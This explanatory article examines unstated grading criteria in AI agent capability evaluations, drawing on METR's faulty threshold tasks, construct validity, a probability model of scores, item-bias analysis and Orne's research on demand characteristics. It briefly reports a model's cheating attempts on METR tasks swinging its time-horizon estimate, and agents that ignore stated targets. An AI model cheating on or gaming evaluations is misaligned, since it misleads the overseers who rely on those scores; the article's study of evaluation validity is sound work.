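# Unstated objectives in AI capability evaluations: what a score measures when the agent is not told the criterion

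## What is an unstated objective in an evaluation?

An unstated objective, or hidden criterion, is something the grader checks that the AI agent's instructions do not mention. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools to write and run programs, edit files or search the web over many steps. Developers and outside testers give agents tasks to learn what they can do, and often report the result as one number, such as the share of tasks passed. When part of that number depends on a requirement the agent never saw, a failure is hard to interpret. The agent may have lacked the ability, had the ability but not known that the requirement counted, or guessed the requirement but not acted on it because nobody had asked.

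METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do on their own, accidentally gave some of its tasks an unstated objective. The tasks were part of the suite behind its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it, and takes the point where the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, METR discovered that several tasks told agents to optimise to a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. In a hypothetical task with a stated score of 90, an agent that stopped at 90 as instructed would fail, while one that ignored the target and continued to 94 would pass. Anthropic reports that the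 error penalised models like Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal got better scores. Anthropic has an interest in this account because its own models lost by the error, but the mismatch between the instructions and the grading is a defect regardless of which models it affected.

METR describes the tasks in its original suite as self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria, and the people whose working times set the difficulty scale generally received the same instructions as the agents. Even so, when METR (2026) released a revised suite in January, it had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring contained errors. A misgraded task matters most where there are few tasks, and the original suite had only 14 that would take a person eight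 hours or more.

### Instructions, graders and hidden tests

The METR case involves two parts of an evaluation that should agree, the instructions and the grader. The grader turns the agent's output into a score, and may be a set of automatic tests, a written rubric or a judge (human or model). A third part, the harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and runs it as an agent. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The agent normally sees the instructions and whatever files and tools the harness provides, but not the grader.

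A hidden criterion is easy to confuse with a hidden test. Suppose an agent is told to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The grader runs the function on twenty lists that the agent has never seen and compares each output with the right answer. The test is hidden, but the criterion is in the instructions. Now suppose the grader also fails any function that changes the original list instead of returning a sorted copy. Many good programmers would write either version, and the instructions don't specify which one is required, so this second criterion is hidden.

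Evaluators have good reason to hide tests. An agent that could read the twenty lists could store twenty answers and never sort anything, which is why *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to isolate agents from the correct results. But hiding a test can also hide a criterion. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work at the command line, in which the instructions call for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look for it at one particular path. The test writers probably meant to test the script, but the tests also check its location, so an agent can write a flawless script and fail. Anthropic's rule for avoiding this is that "everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description."

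### Constructs and validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI agents existed, and their vocabulary fits it well. A construct is the ability or trait that testers want to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls it a theoretical, unobservable attribute and gives an AI capability as an example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K to distinguish the construct from the task and the score. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the score comes from an exact match between the model's answer and the correct one. Evaluators infer the reasoning from these matches because they can't observe it directly.

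Construct validity is how far the evidence supports the inference drawn from a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the score's meaning and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. For example, scores on METR's faulty tasks would be decent evidence about which models overshoot a target they have been told to hit. They are bad evidence about which models are better at optimising, which is how they were interpreted in the time horizon estimate. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence for construct validity.

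Messick names two major threats to construct validity. One is construct under-representation, where a test leaves out part of what it should cover. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives an example from AI. METR manually reviewed 15 code contributions that agents had written for real software projects. Some had passed the human-written automatic tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix even those that passed. The tests covered whether the code worked but missed much of what maintainers require.

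The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick distinguishes two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge give poor readers scores that are too low for what they know. Stray clues, or material that some candidates have seen before, raise scores through construct-irrelevant easiness. A hidden criterion usually adds irrelevant difficulty. METR's threshold tasks had both problems, since they were needlessly hard for models that kept to the target and needlessly easy for models that did not.

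The two threats conflict because correcting under-representation can introduce irrelevant variance, and many hidden criteria may come about this way. A designer learns that automatic tests miss documentation and code style, and adds checks for both so that the grader covers more of the construct. Unless the designer also updates the instructions, each new check is a requirement that the agent has not been told about.

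### Capability and propensity

Whether an unmentioned requirement is relevant depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure capability or propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries and has suitable tools and instructions. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. For example, a model may be able to write documentation but rarely do so unless asked.

Psychology has a close parallel in the distinction between maximal performance and typical behaviour, which the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) credits to Lee Cronbach's work of 1949 and 1960. Tests of maximal performance, which include most intelligence tests, require people to answer questions and solve problems as well as they can. Measures of typical behaviour, such as personality questionnaires, are meant to establish what people would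 commonly do. In 1988 Paul Sackett and two colleagues applied the distinction to work. According to *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance* (2013), they argued that maximum performance occurs when people know they are being evaluated, have been told to exert great effort, and are assessed over a short period. Typical performance occurs over an extended period, when people are unaware of any evaluation and have not been told to do their best. It reflects what they choose to do, and so their motivation more than their ability.

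An instruction to do one's best is of little use to someone who does not know what the best would consist of. This is where a hidden criterion does its damage. On the requirements in the instructions, the agent works under something like maximum conditions: it knows the goal and can put everything into it. On the requirement that the instructions omit, the evaluator sees only what the agent happens to do unprompted, which is typical performance. The grader combines the two, and the total goes out under the name of capability. (Psychologists explain the gap in people largely by motivation. Nobody needs to decide whether a language model has any to see that it, too, must know where to direct its efforts.)

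### Four kinds of hidden criterion

Evaluators leave criteria out of the instructions for different reasons, some of them good, and what a low score means varies with the reason.

Some unstated criteria are plain from the context. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, passes a repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. A bug report seldom says that the rest of the program should keep working, because programmers assume it. Failing on such a point is real evidence that the agent either could not protect the working code or lacks a normal sense of what the job includes. An employer may not care which, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know what the agent could do under explicit instructions, because stating the requirement would fix only the second problem. Anthropic suggests a standard that helps judge whether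 a criterion is plain enough, which is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. If both experts would have named the requirement from the instructions alone, the agent had a fair chance.

Some unstated criteria are arbitrary, and nobody could infer them. The file path in Terminal-Bench is one example. An agent might find it by luck or because it met the benchmark in training, but skill does not help. A low score on such a task shows almost nothing about ability, and Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is most likely broken. METR's thresholds are a worse case, because the instructions pointed away from the real requirement as well as omitting it. Defects like these can account for a large part of a score. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after Anthropic fixed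 a set of faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Ambiguous instructions were only one of those faults, however, and the figures do not separate the effects of the changes.

Some evaluations withhold the goal because they test whether the agent can work it out. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get the sales figures ready for the board. Emails in the agent's folder show that the board is deciding which regional office to close, and the evaluator wants to see whether the agent infers from them that it should break the figures down by region. Including that in the instructions would give away the answer. A low score is evidence that the agent is weak at inferring the goal, provided that two conditions hold. The folder must contain enough information to determine what the manager wants, or the criterion is arbitrary. The agent must also be able to produce regional figures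 when told to, or the score reflects its arithmetic.

Some evaluations withhold the criterion because they measure what a model does without being told. Anthropic built tests of whether Claude searches the web for questions that need it, such as the weather, and refrains for those it can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the prompt had told Claude to search, the tests could not have measured whether it chooses to. The same applies to more serious behaviour, such as whether an agent reports its own mistakes or leaves files outside its task alone. These tests measure propensity rather than capability. It is useful to know that a model never volunteers that the code in front of it has a security hole, but the model might find every such hole if asked.

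The kind of unstated objective a grader contains depends on what the score is meant to show. A check for documentation is fair if the claim is that the agent behaves like a good engineer unprompted, but unfair if the claim is that the agent cannot document code. Messick made a similar point about school testing, where skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". He called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score is meant to show before deciding which criteria can fairly be left unstated.

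### Why a low score matters for safety

Safety decisions often rely on low scores, while product decisions rarely do. Before releasing a model, developers argue that it falls below the thresholds they have set for dangerous capabilities. METR's (2025) review of an Anthropic risk report lists among its materials the internal evidence from which Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not exceed its autonomy threshold. In assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months, relying partly on the trend in time horizons. In November, METR (2026) published its view, which it called uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

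*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a capability claim only if the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success. Its concern is scores inflated by agents that find a shortcut. To conclude from a failure that an agent lacks the ability, the ability must also be sufficient for success. Zhu and colleagues ask for both necessity and sufficiency at two steps: an agent should be able to do the task if and only if it has the target capability, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent did the task. A hidden criterion can make the second step fail, because the grader records a failure even though the agent did everything in its instructions. Underrating a model in this way is more dangerous than overrating it, because the model may be released without precautions against an ability it has, while overrating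 leads to precautions against an ability it lacks.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change an estimate. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, an eWeek report of July 2026, gives the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours if METR counted its attempts at cheating as failures, and as more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

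In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that the software tasks could not establish that bound. Drawing also on past trends and information from Anthropic, it judged that the model likely could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Choosing the right measure of success is part of a researcher's job, so this weakness should count against the model's ability to run such a project alone, but much less against what it could do if someone specified the measure. To estimate the latter, evaluators have to do the extra work of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best.

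## What does a score measure when the agent is not told the criterion?

A simple formula shows how one score combines the effects of inability, not knowing the criterion, and not acting on it. The formula is an illustration, not an established result, and the figures in its worked examples are invented. Psychologists use similar formulas for people taking tests.

### The formula

Take the manager who asks an agent to get the sales figures ready for the board, and suppose the grader passes the work only if it breaks the figures down by region. Four probabilities determine the score:

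- q is the chance that the agent works out the criterion, here by reading the emails about closing a regional office.
- w is the chance that it then acts on the criterion instead of keeping to the literal request.
- c is the chance that it succeeds if it acts, which means getting the regional breakdown right.
- b is the chance that it meets the criterion without aiming at it, perhaps because it usually splits sales by region anyway.

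Of the four, c is the closest to capability. The agent aims at the criterion only if it both works it out and acts on it, which has probability qw. It then succeeds with probability c, so this route adds qwc to the score. In all other runs, a share of 1 − qw, the agent isn't aiming at the criterion and meets it with probability b, which adds (1 − qw)b. The hidden-criterion score S is the sum:

S = qwc + (1 − qw)b

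Collecting terms gives S = b + qw(c − b). The score is b, the level that luck and habit provide, plus a fraction qw of the distance from b to c.

Now suppose the evaluator adds the criterion to the instructions, and that this sets q to 1 and changes nothing else. The told score is b + w(c − b). Subtracting the hidden score leaves the rise:

w(c − b) − qw(c − b) = (1 − q)w(c − b)

Telling an agent the criterion does not raise its score if the agent always works it out anyway (so 1 − q is zero), never acts on it, or does no better by trying than by luck. The score rises most for a capable agent that is willing to act on the criterion but has no idea what it is.

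The assumption that nothing else changes is strong, because instructions can reveal part of the solution along with the goal. For example, the instruction "Break the figures down by region, using the office codes in the last column" raises c as well as q, so the score rises by more than the formula predicts.

### How the better model can score lower

Suppose two models always act on a criterion once they have worked it out (w = 1) and meet it by luck 5% of the time (b = 0.05). Model A is very capable but bad at guessing what the grader wants, while Model B is less capable but good at guessing this.

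| | c | q | Hidden score | Told score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.60 |
| Model A, guessing better | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.90 |

Model A's hidden score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, and model B's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545, so B leads by 15.5 points. When the instructions state the criterion, A leads by 30 points. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes of order among real models tested with and without full instructions.

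The last row is for a hypothetical new release of A that works out the criterion 90% of the time, with c unchanged. Anyone tracking progress by this benchmark would see the hidden score more than double, from 0.39 to 0.815, although the model is no better at producing a regional breakdown. It may have learned more about what managers want, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

If the claim is about agents that serve managers who give vague requests, neither the reversal nor the climb is an error. B was better than the old A for that purpose, and the new A has improved. The only error is to read the hidden score as c.

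If A and B were equally bad at guessing, with q = 0.4 for both, they would score 0.39 and 0.27. Their order would be right, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 12, and both would look much weaker than they are. A hidden criterion can therefore understate the ability of every model on a leaderboard without changing the ranking.

### When telling the agent lowers the score

Stating the criterion lowers the score when b exceeds c, because the rise, (1 − q)w(c − b), is then negative. For example, a grader might check whether a spreadsheet's formatting survives an edit. An agent that ignores formatting leaves it intact in 80% of runs (b = 0.8), while one that tries to preserve it writes a script to copy the styles and succeeds in only 60% (c = 0.6). With q = 0.4 and w = 1, stating the criterion lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.6.

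People taking multiple-choice tests can be in the same position. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* (Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) discusses students who skim a question and pick an answer almost at once. This low effort can make able students look less able than they are, because they lose marks on questions they could have solved. It can also make weaker students look more able, because a quick guess is sometimes right on a question they would have got wrong after working on it.

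When scores are near zero, a negative difference is weak evidence about the effect of stating a criterion, and it need not mean that the agent did better by luck than by skill. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one small model, Qwen3.8-27B, met 5.9% of requirements when the instructions left most of them out and only 0.6% when they stated them all. But 14 of the 18 failed Qwen and Gemma runs that the researchers audited had ended with the agent repeating identical calls or filling its context by rereading files.

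Stating the goal can also lower w, because the agent may refuse. If w′ is the chance that the agent acts once told, the change in score becomes (w′ − qw)(c − b), which is negative whenever c exceeds b and w′ is less than qw. Suppose an agent has to tidy up a program, and the grader secretly checks whether it finds an exploitable flaw. With q = 0.8, w = 1, c = 0.9 and b = 0.05, it scores 0.73. Asked outright for an exploitable flaw, the agent refuses 70% of the time and its score falls to about 0.3, or to 0.27 if refusing means doing no work at all. Its ability to find the flaw, c, is still 0.9. Telling the agent the criterion makes the score a better guide to capability only if the agent is willing to do what the instructions ask.

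### Several hidden criteria

Agent tasks often have several requirements, and many graders pass only work that meets all of them. If an agent meets each of five hidden criteria 80% of the time, and the five are independent, it passes 33% of the tasks (0.8⁵). If stating the criteria raised each chance to 95%, it would pass 77%. Hiding the criteria would then lower the pass rate by about 45 points while lowering the chance of meeting each criterion by only 15.

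This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. An agent that fails each of the five criteria on a fifth of tasks would pass 80% of tasks if its failures always coincided, and none if they never did.

The benchmark that Liu and colleagues built has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each, and its partial instructions cover at most two of the five. Given those instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% of the requirements at its first attempt. If the requirements were independent and equally hard, it would have met all five on about 3% of the tasks, but it did so on 10.9%. Kimi-K3 met 68.8% of the requirements, for which the same calculation gives 15%, and it completed 21.9% of the tasks. Requirements evidently tend to be met or missed together, no doubt partly because some tasks are easier than others. Even so, both agents completed a much smaller share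 of the tasks than of the individual requirements.

### Why more tasks do not remove the bias

Collecting more data reduces the noise in a score, because errors that vary from one sample of tasks to the next average out, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes every measurement in the same direction.

The usual measure of noise is the standard error. For a simple average, this is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, according to *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Using a hundred times as many tasks therefore cuts the noise to a tenth. Model A's hidden score of 0.39 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way on 100 tasks, and about 1 point on 10,000. Both intervals would centre on roughly 0.39, although the model's real chance of success when it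 tries is 0.9.

Adding tasks also makes the wrong ranking more likely. On 25 tasks, A would outscore B by luck about one time in ten. On 10,000, it practically never would, and the evaluator would be almost certain that B, the less capable model, was better.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. But if that population leaves out the same criteria, the wider interval is still centred on the same wrong value.

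Liu and colleagues ran their whole evaluation of GPT-5.6-Luna three times. On average, the model met 85.2% of requirements with full instructions and 44.7% with partial ones. The standard deviations between repetitions were only 1.0 and 2.7 points. Someone who ran only the partial version would have seen a stable score near 45%, and repeating it would not have revealed that the same model could score 40 points higher with full instructions.

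### Why one score cannot separate the causes

An evaluator who sees a score of 0.39 cannot tell from it which of three kinds of agent they tested, even if they know that b is 0.05. The agent may be model A, which works out the criterion 40% of the time and nearly always succeeds when it does. It may work out the criterion every time but act on it only 40% of the time, with the same high success rate when it acts. Or it may always work out the criterion and act on it, but succeed only 39% of the time.

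The evaluator has one equation and several unknowns. Even if b and c were known, the evaluator could not separate q from w, because the formula contains only their product. Paired designs therefore run the same task with and without the criterion stated. Stating it would raise the score to 0.9 if the agent had not known about the criterion, but the score would stay at 0.39 if the agent lacked the ability. If the agent knew but held back, the result would depend on whether an explicit request made it act.

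Cognitive psychologists meet this problem when they infer hidden mental steps from visible answers. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) describes a memory test in which people say whether a word was on an earlier list. They recognise a word from the list with probability D and, if they don't, guess "yes" with probability g, so the chance of a correct "yes" is D + (1 − D)g. This is the formula for S with D in place of qw, g in place of b, and c set to 1.

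Such models must not have more unknowns than the data have independent response categories. A pass rate supplies only one, since the failure rate follows from it. Psychologists address this by designing experiments that yield more kinds of response. In one design that Erdfelder and colleagues describe, researchers want to estimate the probabilities that a person stores two related words as a pair, retrieves a stored pair, and remembers a single word. They mix unrelated single words into the list and record whether people recall those words, and whether they recall both words of a pair together, both apart, one or neither. This gives four independent categories for three unknowns.

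Educational testers use timing for the same purpose. According to *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models*, Wise and DeMars treat every answer as either a rapid guess, which is right about as often as chance, or a real attempt, which is more likely to be right the more able the person is. An answer faster than some threshold counts as a guess. Deribo and colleagues set their threshold at a tenth of the average time for the question, up to ten seconds.

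For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the record of what they did, which can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs with partial instructions. In 21% of them, a test the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent made no edit to fix it in four submissions. This looks like a low w, since the agent had the evidence. But the agent may not have recognised that the printed line mattered, in which case the problem was q.

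The formula also assumes that the grader is always right. No values of q, w and c can explain a failure caused by a grading error or a broken task. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected work that did the task, such as a correct list of the five posts requested. In the other seven the task itself was broken, as when a question about a laptop's battery ran on a machine that had none.

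### Differential item functioning

Test theory has a method for finding questions on which something other than ability affects the result. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for the testing company ETS, defines differential item functioning (DIF) as occurring when people in different groups, with about equal knowledge and skill, perform very differently on an item, which is a single question or task. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", a plain difference between groups, and emphasizes comparing like with like. In the invented example, A's lead over B when both know the criterion is impact. The difference between the two versions of A, which have the same c but score 0.39 and 0.815, is DIF.

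*Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2025) describes a cause of differential item functioning (DIF) that closely fits hidden criteria. DIF requires an item that calls on a skill the test was not meant to measure, such as test-taking or reading, and groups that differ in that skill. A story problem written for nine-year-olds may measure both reading and mathematics at that age, but only mathematics among older children who all read well. With a hidden criterion, the unintended skill is working out the criterion. If all models are equally bad at this, there is no DIF, no matter how far their scores fall.

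Agent evaluations may be especially prone to the problem, because the agent must produce a piece of work rather than choose among answers. *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Performance Tests* (Zwick, Donoghue and Grima, 1993) warned that some tests of this kind may be more likely than conventional ones to measure irrelevant factors, despite a belief that they are fairer.

To look for differential item functioning (DIF), testers usually match people on their total score. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to this problem. Testers using the procedure sort people into bands of similar ability and compare the groups' results on one item within each band. A large difference is a reason to examine the item, but it doesn't prove that the item is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a nursing licensing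 exam on which women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge.

Zieky also warns that a fair item can show DIF if the total score used to match people mostly measures a different skill, as when a test that is mostly algebra includes a few geometry questions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) may have run into this problem in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, when they applied DIF analysis to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall tendencies to refuse, and found DIF on 13 of 398 items. When they scored direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one item still showed DIF. The mixture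 of item types probably caused most of the original differences, although Stewart and colleagues caution that matching within a type can also hide real differences between developers. They found no DIF between closed and open models, even though the average scores of the two groups differed widely (0.776 and 0.507).

Language has a much larger effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English on 48.3% of the items tested in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and on 31.8% in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across both, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU and tied for the highest on MGSM. The unintended skill being measured is presumably reading the language, though flawed translations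 could have the same effect.

All these comparisons need a sound measure of ability to match people on, but the total score includes the suspect items. ETS therefore removes items that show high DIF in a preliminary analysis and matches people again on the rest. This works if most of the test is sound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that if every item may be affected, one cannot tell DIF from a real difference in ability using the data alone. A less able group would produce the same pattern of answers as an equally able group that faces an equivalent handicap on every item. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that enough items are unaffected, and in the simplest case more than half is enough.

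A benchmark that hides a criterion in every task fails that condition. If model A is equally bad at guessing all the criteria, no single task stands out, and the evaluator attributes the whole shortfall to lower ability. To detect this mistake, the evaluator needs some tasks on which A is known to have understood the criterion.

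## What happens when people or models guess what a test is about?

To learn whether an agent understood a hidden criterion, an evaluator has to find out what the agent took the task to be about. Psychologists have faced this problem for more than sixty years, because volunteers wonder what an experiment is for, form a theory and often act on it. Orne (1962), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, called the cues that feed these theories demand characteristics. They include campus rumours about the study, the way the researchers recruited people, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. Orne wrote that if people take the same test before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected."

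### The good subject

Orne wanted to know whether hypnotised people obey more readily than others, so he needed a task that unhypnotised people would refuse or soon abandon. One task he tried was adding adjacent pairs of random digits. Each person received about 2,000 sheets, and each sheet required 224 additions. The experimenter took away the person's watch, told them to keep working and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up while the person was still working.

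The researchers then tried to make the work obviously pointless. After each sheet, people had to pick up a card of instructions, which were always to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. They kept this up for several hours too, with little sign of hostility. When the researchers asked afterwards, people generally said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

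These were informal pilots with three or four people in each group, so they show what can happen but not how often. People guessed correctly that Orne's team was recording how long they would continue, although the team was hoping for a short time. Because of that guess, the recorded time measured their stamina at something they thought worthwhile instead of their patience with a pointless task.

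Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and want to be "good subjects", so they try to work out its true purpose and respond in a way that supports it. In one of his earlier studies, an effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. This fits his explanation, but he acknowledged that in such cases people may infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour rather than behave in line with it. He also suspected that when cues are blatant, people who become fully conscious of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way.

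People's beliefs about what counts as doing well can even reverse a finding. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes a lie-detector experiment in which each person drew a numbered card and kept the number secret. A recording then read out all the possible numbers while a polygraph measured the electrical response of their skin. The experimenters told one group that the machine fails only on psychopaths and habitual liars, so they had reason to hope it would catch them. They told another group that highly intelligent and mature people can sometimes fool it, so this group had reason to hope it would not. After the first round, the experimenters told a random half of each group that the machine had found their number, and told the other half that it had not.

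In the second round, people who had got their wish were harder to detect and people who had been disappointed were easier to detect, so being told that the machine had caught them had opposite effects on the two groups. A 1952 experiment had found only that people became harder to detect after being caught. That would have been a problem for police interrogators, who try hard to convince suspects that the machine works. But suspects want to escape detection, while many of the student volunteers apparently wanted to prove that they were not habitual liars.

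### Sensory deprivation without the deprivation

Early studies of sensory deprivation reported that people cut off from normal sights and sounds had hallucinations and other disturbances of perception. Orne noticed that these disturbances typically began about two thirds of the way through the session, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. This pattern is easier to explain if people were responding to what they thought should happen in such a session than if lack of stimulation was the cause. Former participants told his team that they had known what behaviour was expected of them.

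In an experiment published in 1964, Orne and Karl Scheibe therefore kept the trappings of sensory-deprivation studies but removed the deprivation. People in the main group had a physical examination, gave a medical history and signed a release form. To reassure them, the experimenter pointed out a tray of syringes and emergency drugs. He also asked them to report anything strange they saw, heard or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" they could press to get out at once. They then spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and some optional arithmetic. Ten control subjects were told they were controls for a sensory-deprivation study, then spent four hours in the same conditions without the panic button.

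All participants took ten tests from earlier deprivation studies, both before and after. Of the 14 measures that Orne and Scheibe could quantify, 13 differed between the groups in the predicted direction. Six were significant at the 10% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and a statistical test of all the measures together gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.001.

The experiment was small and the 10% threshold was lenient, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern. The control group makes the result harder to interpret, because people who know they are controls have reason to expect that nothing will happen to them. The experiment therefore compares two groups with different expectations and has no group without any. As Orne pointed out, it also doesn't show what real deprivation does. It does show that the release forms and the panic button could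 have produced many of the earlier studies' results.

### Quasi-controls

Orne developed three techniques for finding out what a procedure suggests to the people who go through it. He called them quasi-controls because they resemble control groups, except that the people in them help the researcher think about the experiment.

The simplest way to find out whether people guessed what a test was about is to ask them afterwards. Orne advised starting with a very general question, refusing to accept "I don't know", and using an interviewer who had not seen how the person behaved. The main danger is what he called a "pact of ignorance". Subjects suspect that knowing too much will disqualify them, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose their data, so neither pursues the question very far. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, cite an experiment by Nichols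 and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start and none admitted to knowing it at the end.

Detailed questions about what people guessed may prompt them to claim they guessed the purpose. In 1969 the psychologist Monte Page used a 17-item questionnaire to study people who had apparently learned to like nonsense syllables by seeing them paired with pleasant words. He found the effect only in people who had noticed both the pairings and the purpose of the experiment. Arthur Staats, whose work Page was attacking, replied that Page's questionnaire had practically instructed people to claim they had seen through the experiment.

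The non-experiment avoids part of this difficulty. Researchers show people the room and the equipment, explain the whole procedure, and ask them to respond as if they had gone through it. Since these people never take part, they cannot be inferring the hypothesis from their own behaviour. When the psychologist Daryl Bem did this in 1967 with well-known experiments on cognitive dissonance, his participants answered much like the original subjects. Ordinary people could evidently predict results that advocates of dissonance theory had presented as contrary to common sense.

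Orne's third technique uses simulators. In his hypnosis research, he asked people who could not be hypnotised to pretend to be hypnotised in front of an experimenter who did not know which subjects were pretending. The simulators fooled even well-trained hypnotists. If simulators can reproduce a behaviour, seeing it in hypnotised people is no evidence that hypnosis has special powers.

If people can produce the expected result without receiving a treatment, that is not evidence that the treatment has no effect. Suppose researchers describe three sleeping capsules to someone who never takes them, then ask that person to do a concentration test as if they had swallowed them. The person will probably do badly, as a drowsy person would, but the capsules would still put people to sleep. Orne therefore insisted that quasi-controls can never prove that demand characteristics caused a result, and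 can only show that an experiment has not ruled them out. In terms of the earlier formula, a non-experiment shows whether the procedure contains enough cues for people to work out the criterion (a high q), but not whether the real subjects acted on it (w).

### From cue to behaviour

Corneille and Lush divide the path from cue to behaviour into three steps, which correspond roughly to q, w and c. People form a belief about the hypothesis, they may or may not be motivated to go along with it, and they need some way of producing the response.

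At the first step, a person may be right about the hypothesis, be mistaken about it, or have no theory. The formula uses b, the chance of meeting the criterion by luck or habit, for both of the last two cases. But a wrong guess can be worse than no guess. If the agent preparing sales figures for the board decides that the manager wants brevity, it may cut a regional table it would otherwise have included. Agents that speculate freely about hidden criteria could therefore have a lower b than agents that simply do the job.

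At the second step, Corneille and Lush contrast compliant people with "reactant" ones, who work against the hypothesis because they want to assert their independence or are anxious about how others will judge them. A compliant person who guesses the hypothesis wrong may accidentally undermine the experiment, and a reactant person who gets it backwards may support the hypothesis.

The third step is easy to overlook. People can fake an answer on a questionnaire, bite their tongue to raise a physiological reading, or deliberately imagine something until they feel it. Corneille and Lush argue that some people also produce a real experience to fit what they expect, without realising it. In one of their examples, people tasted distilled water in an experiment that required them to say whether it contained salt. About 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

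None of these methods helps much on a test of ability. A student can pretend to like a nonsense syllable, and perhaps come to like it, but cannot solve an equation by knowing that the examiner wants it solved. Orne observed in 1969 that demand characteristics matter relatively little when a study measures people's best possible performance. They matter far more in studies of attitudes or of treatments such as drugs and hypnosis. An ordinary ability test is protected from this problem because everyone already knows what the examiner wants, but hiding the criterion removes that protection.

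### How large are the effects in people?

Orne showed that demand characteristics could change results, but his experiments were too small to establish how much they usually do. Larger studies have since measured the effect by telling some participants the hypothesis and comparing their behaviour with that of participants who were not told.

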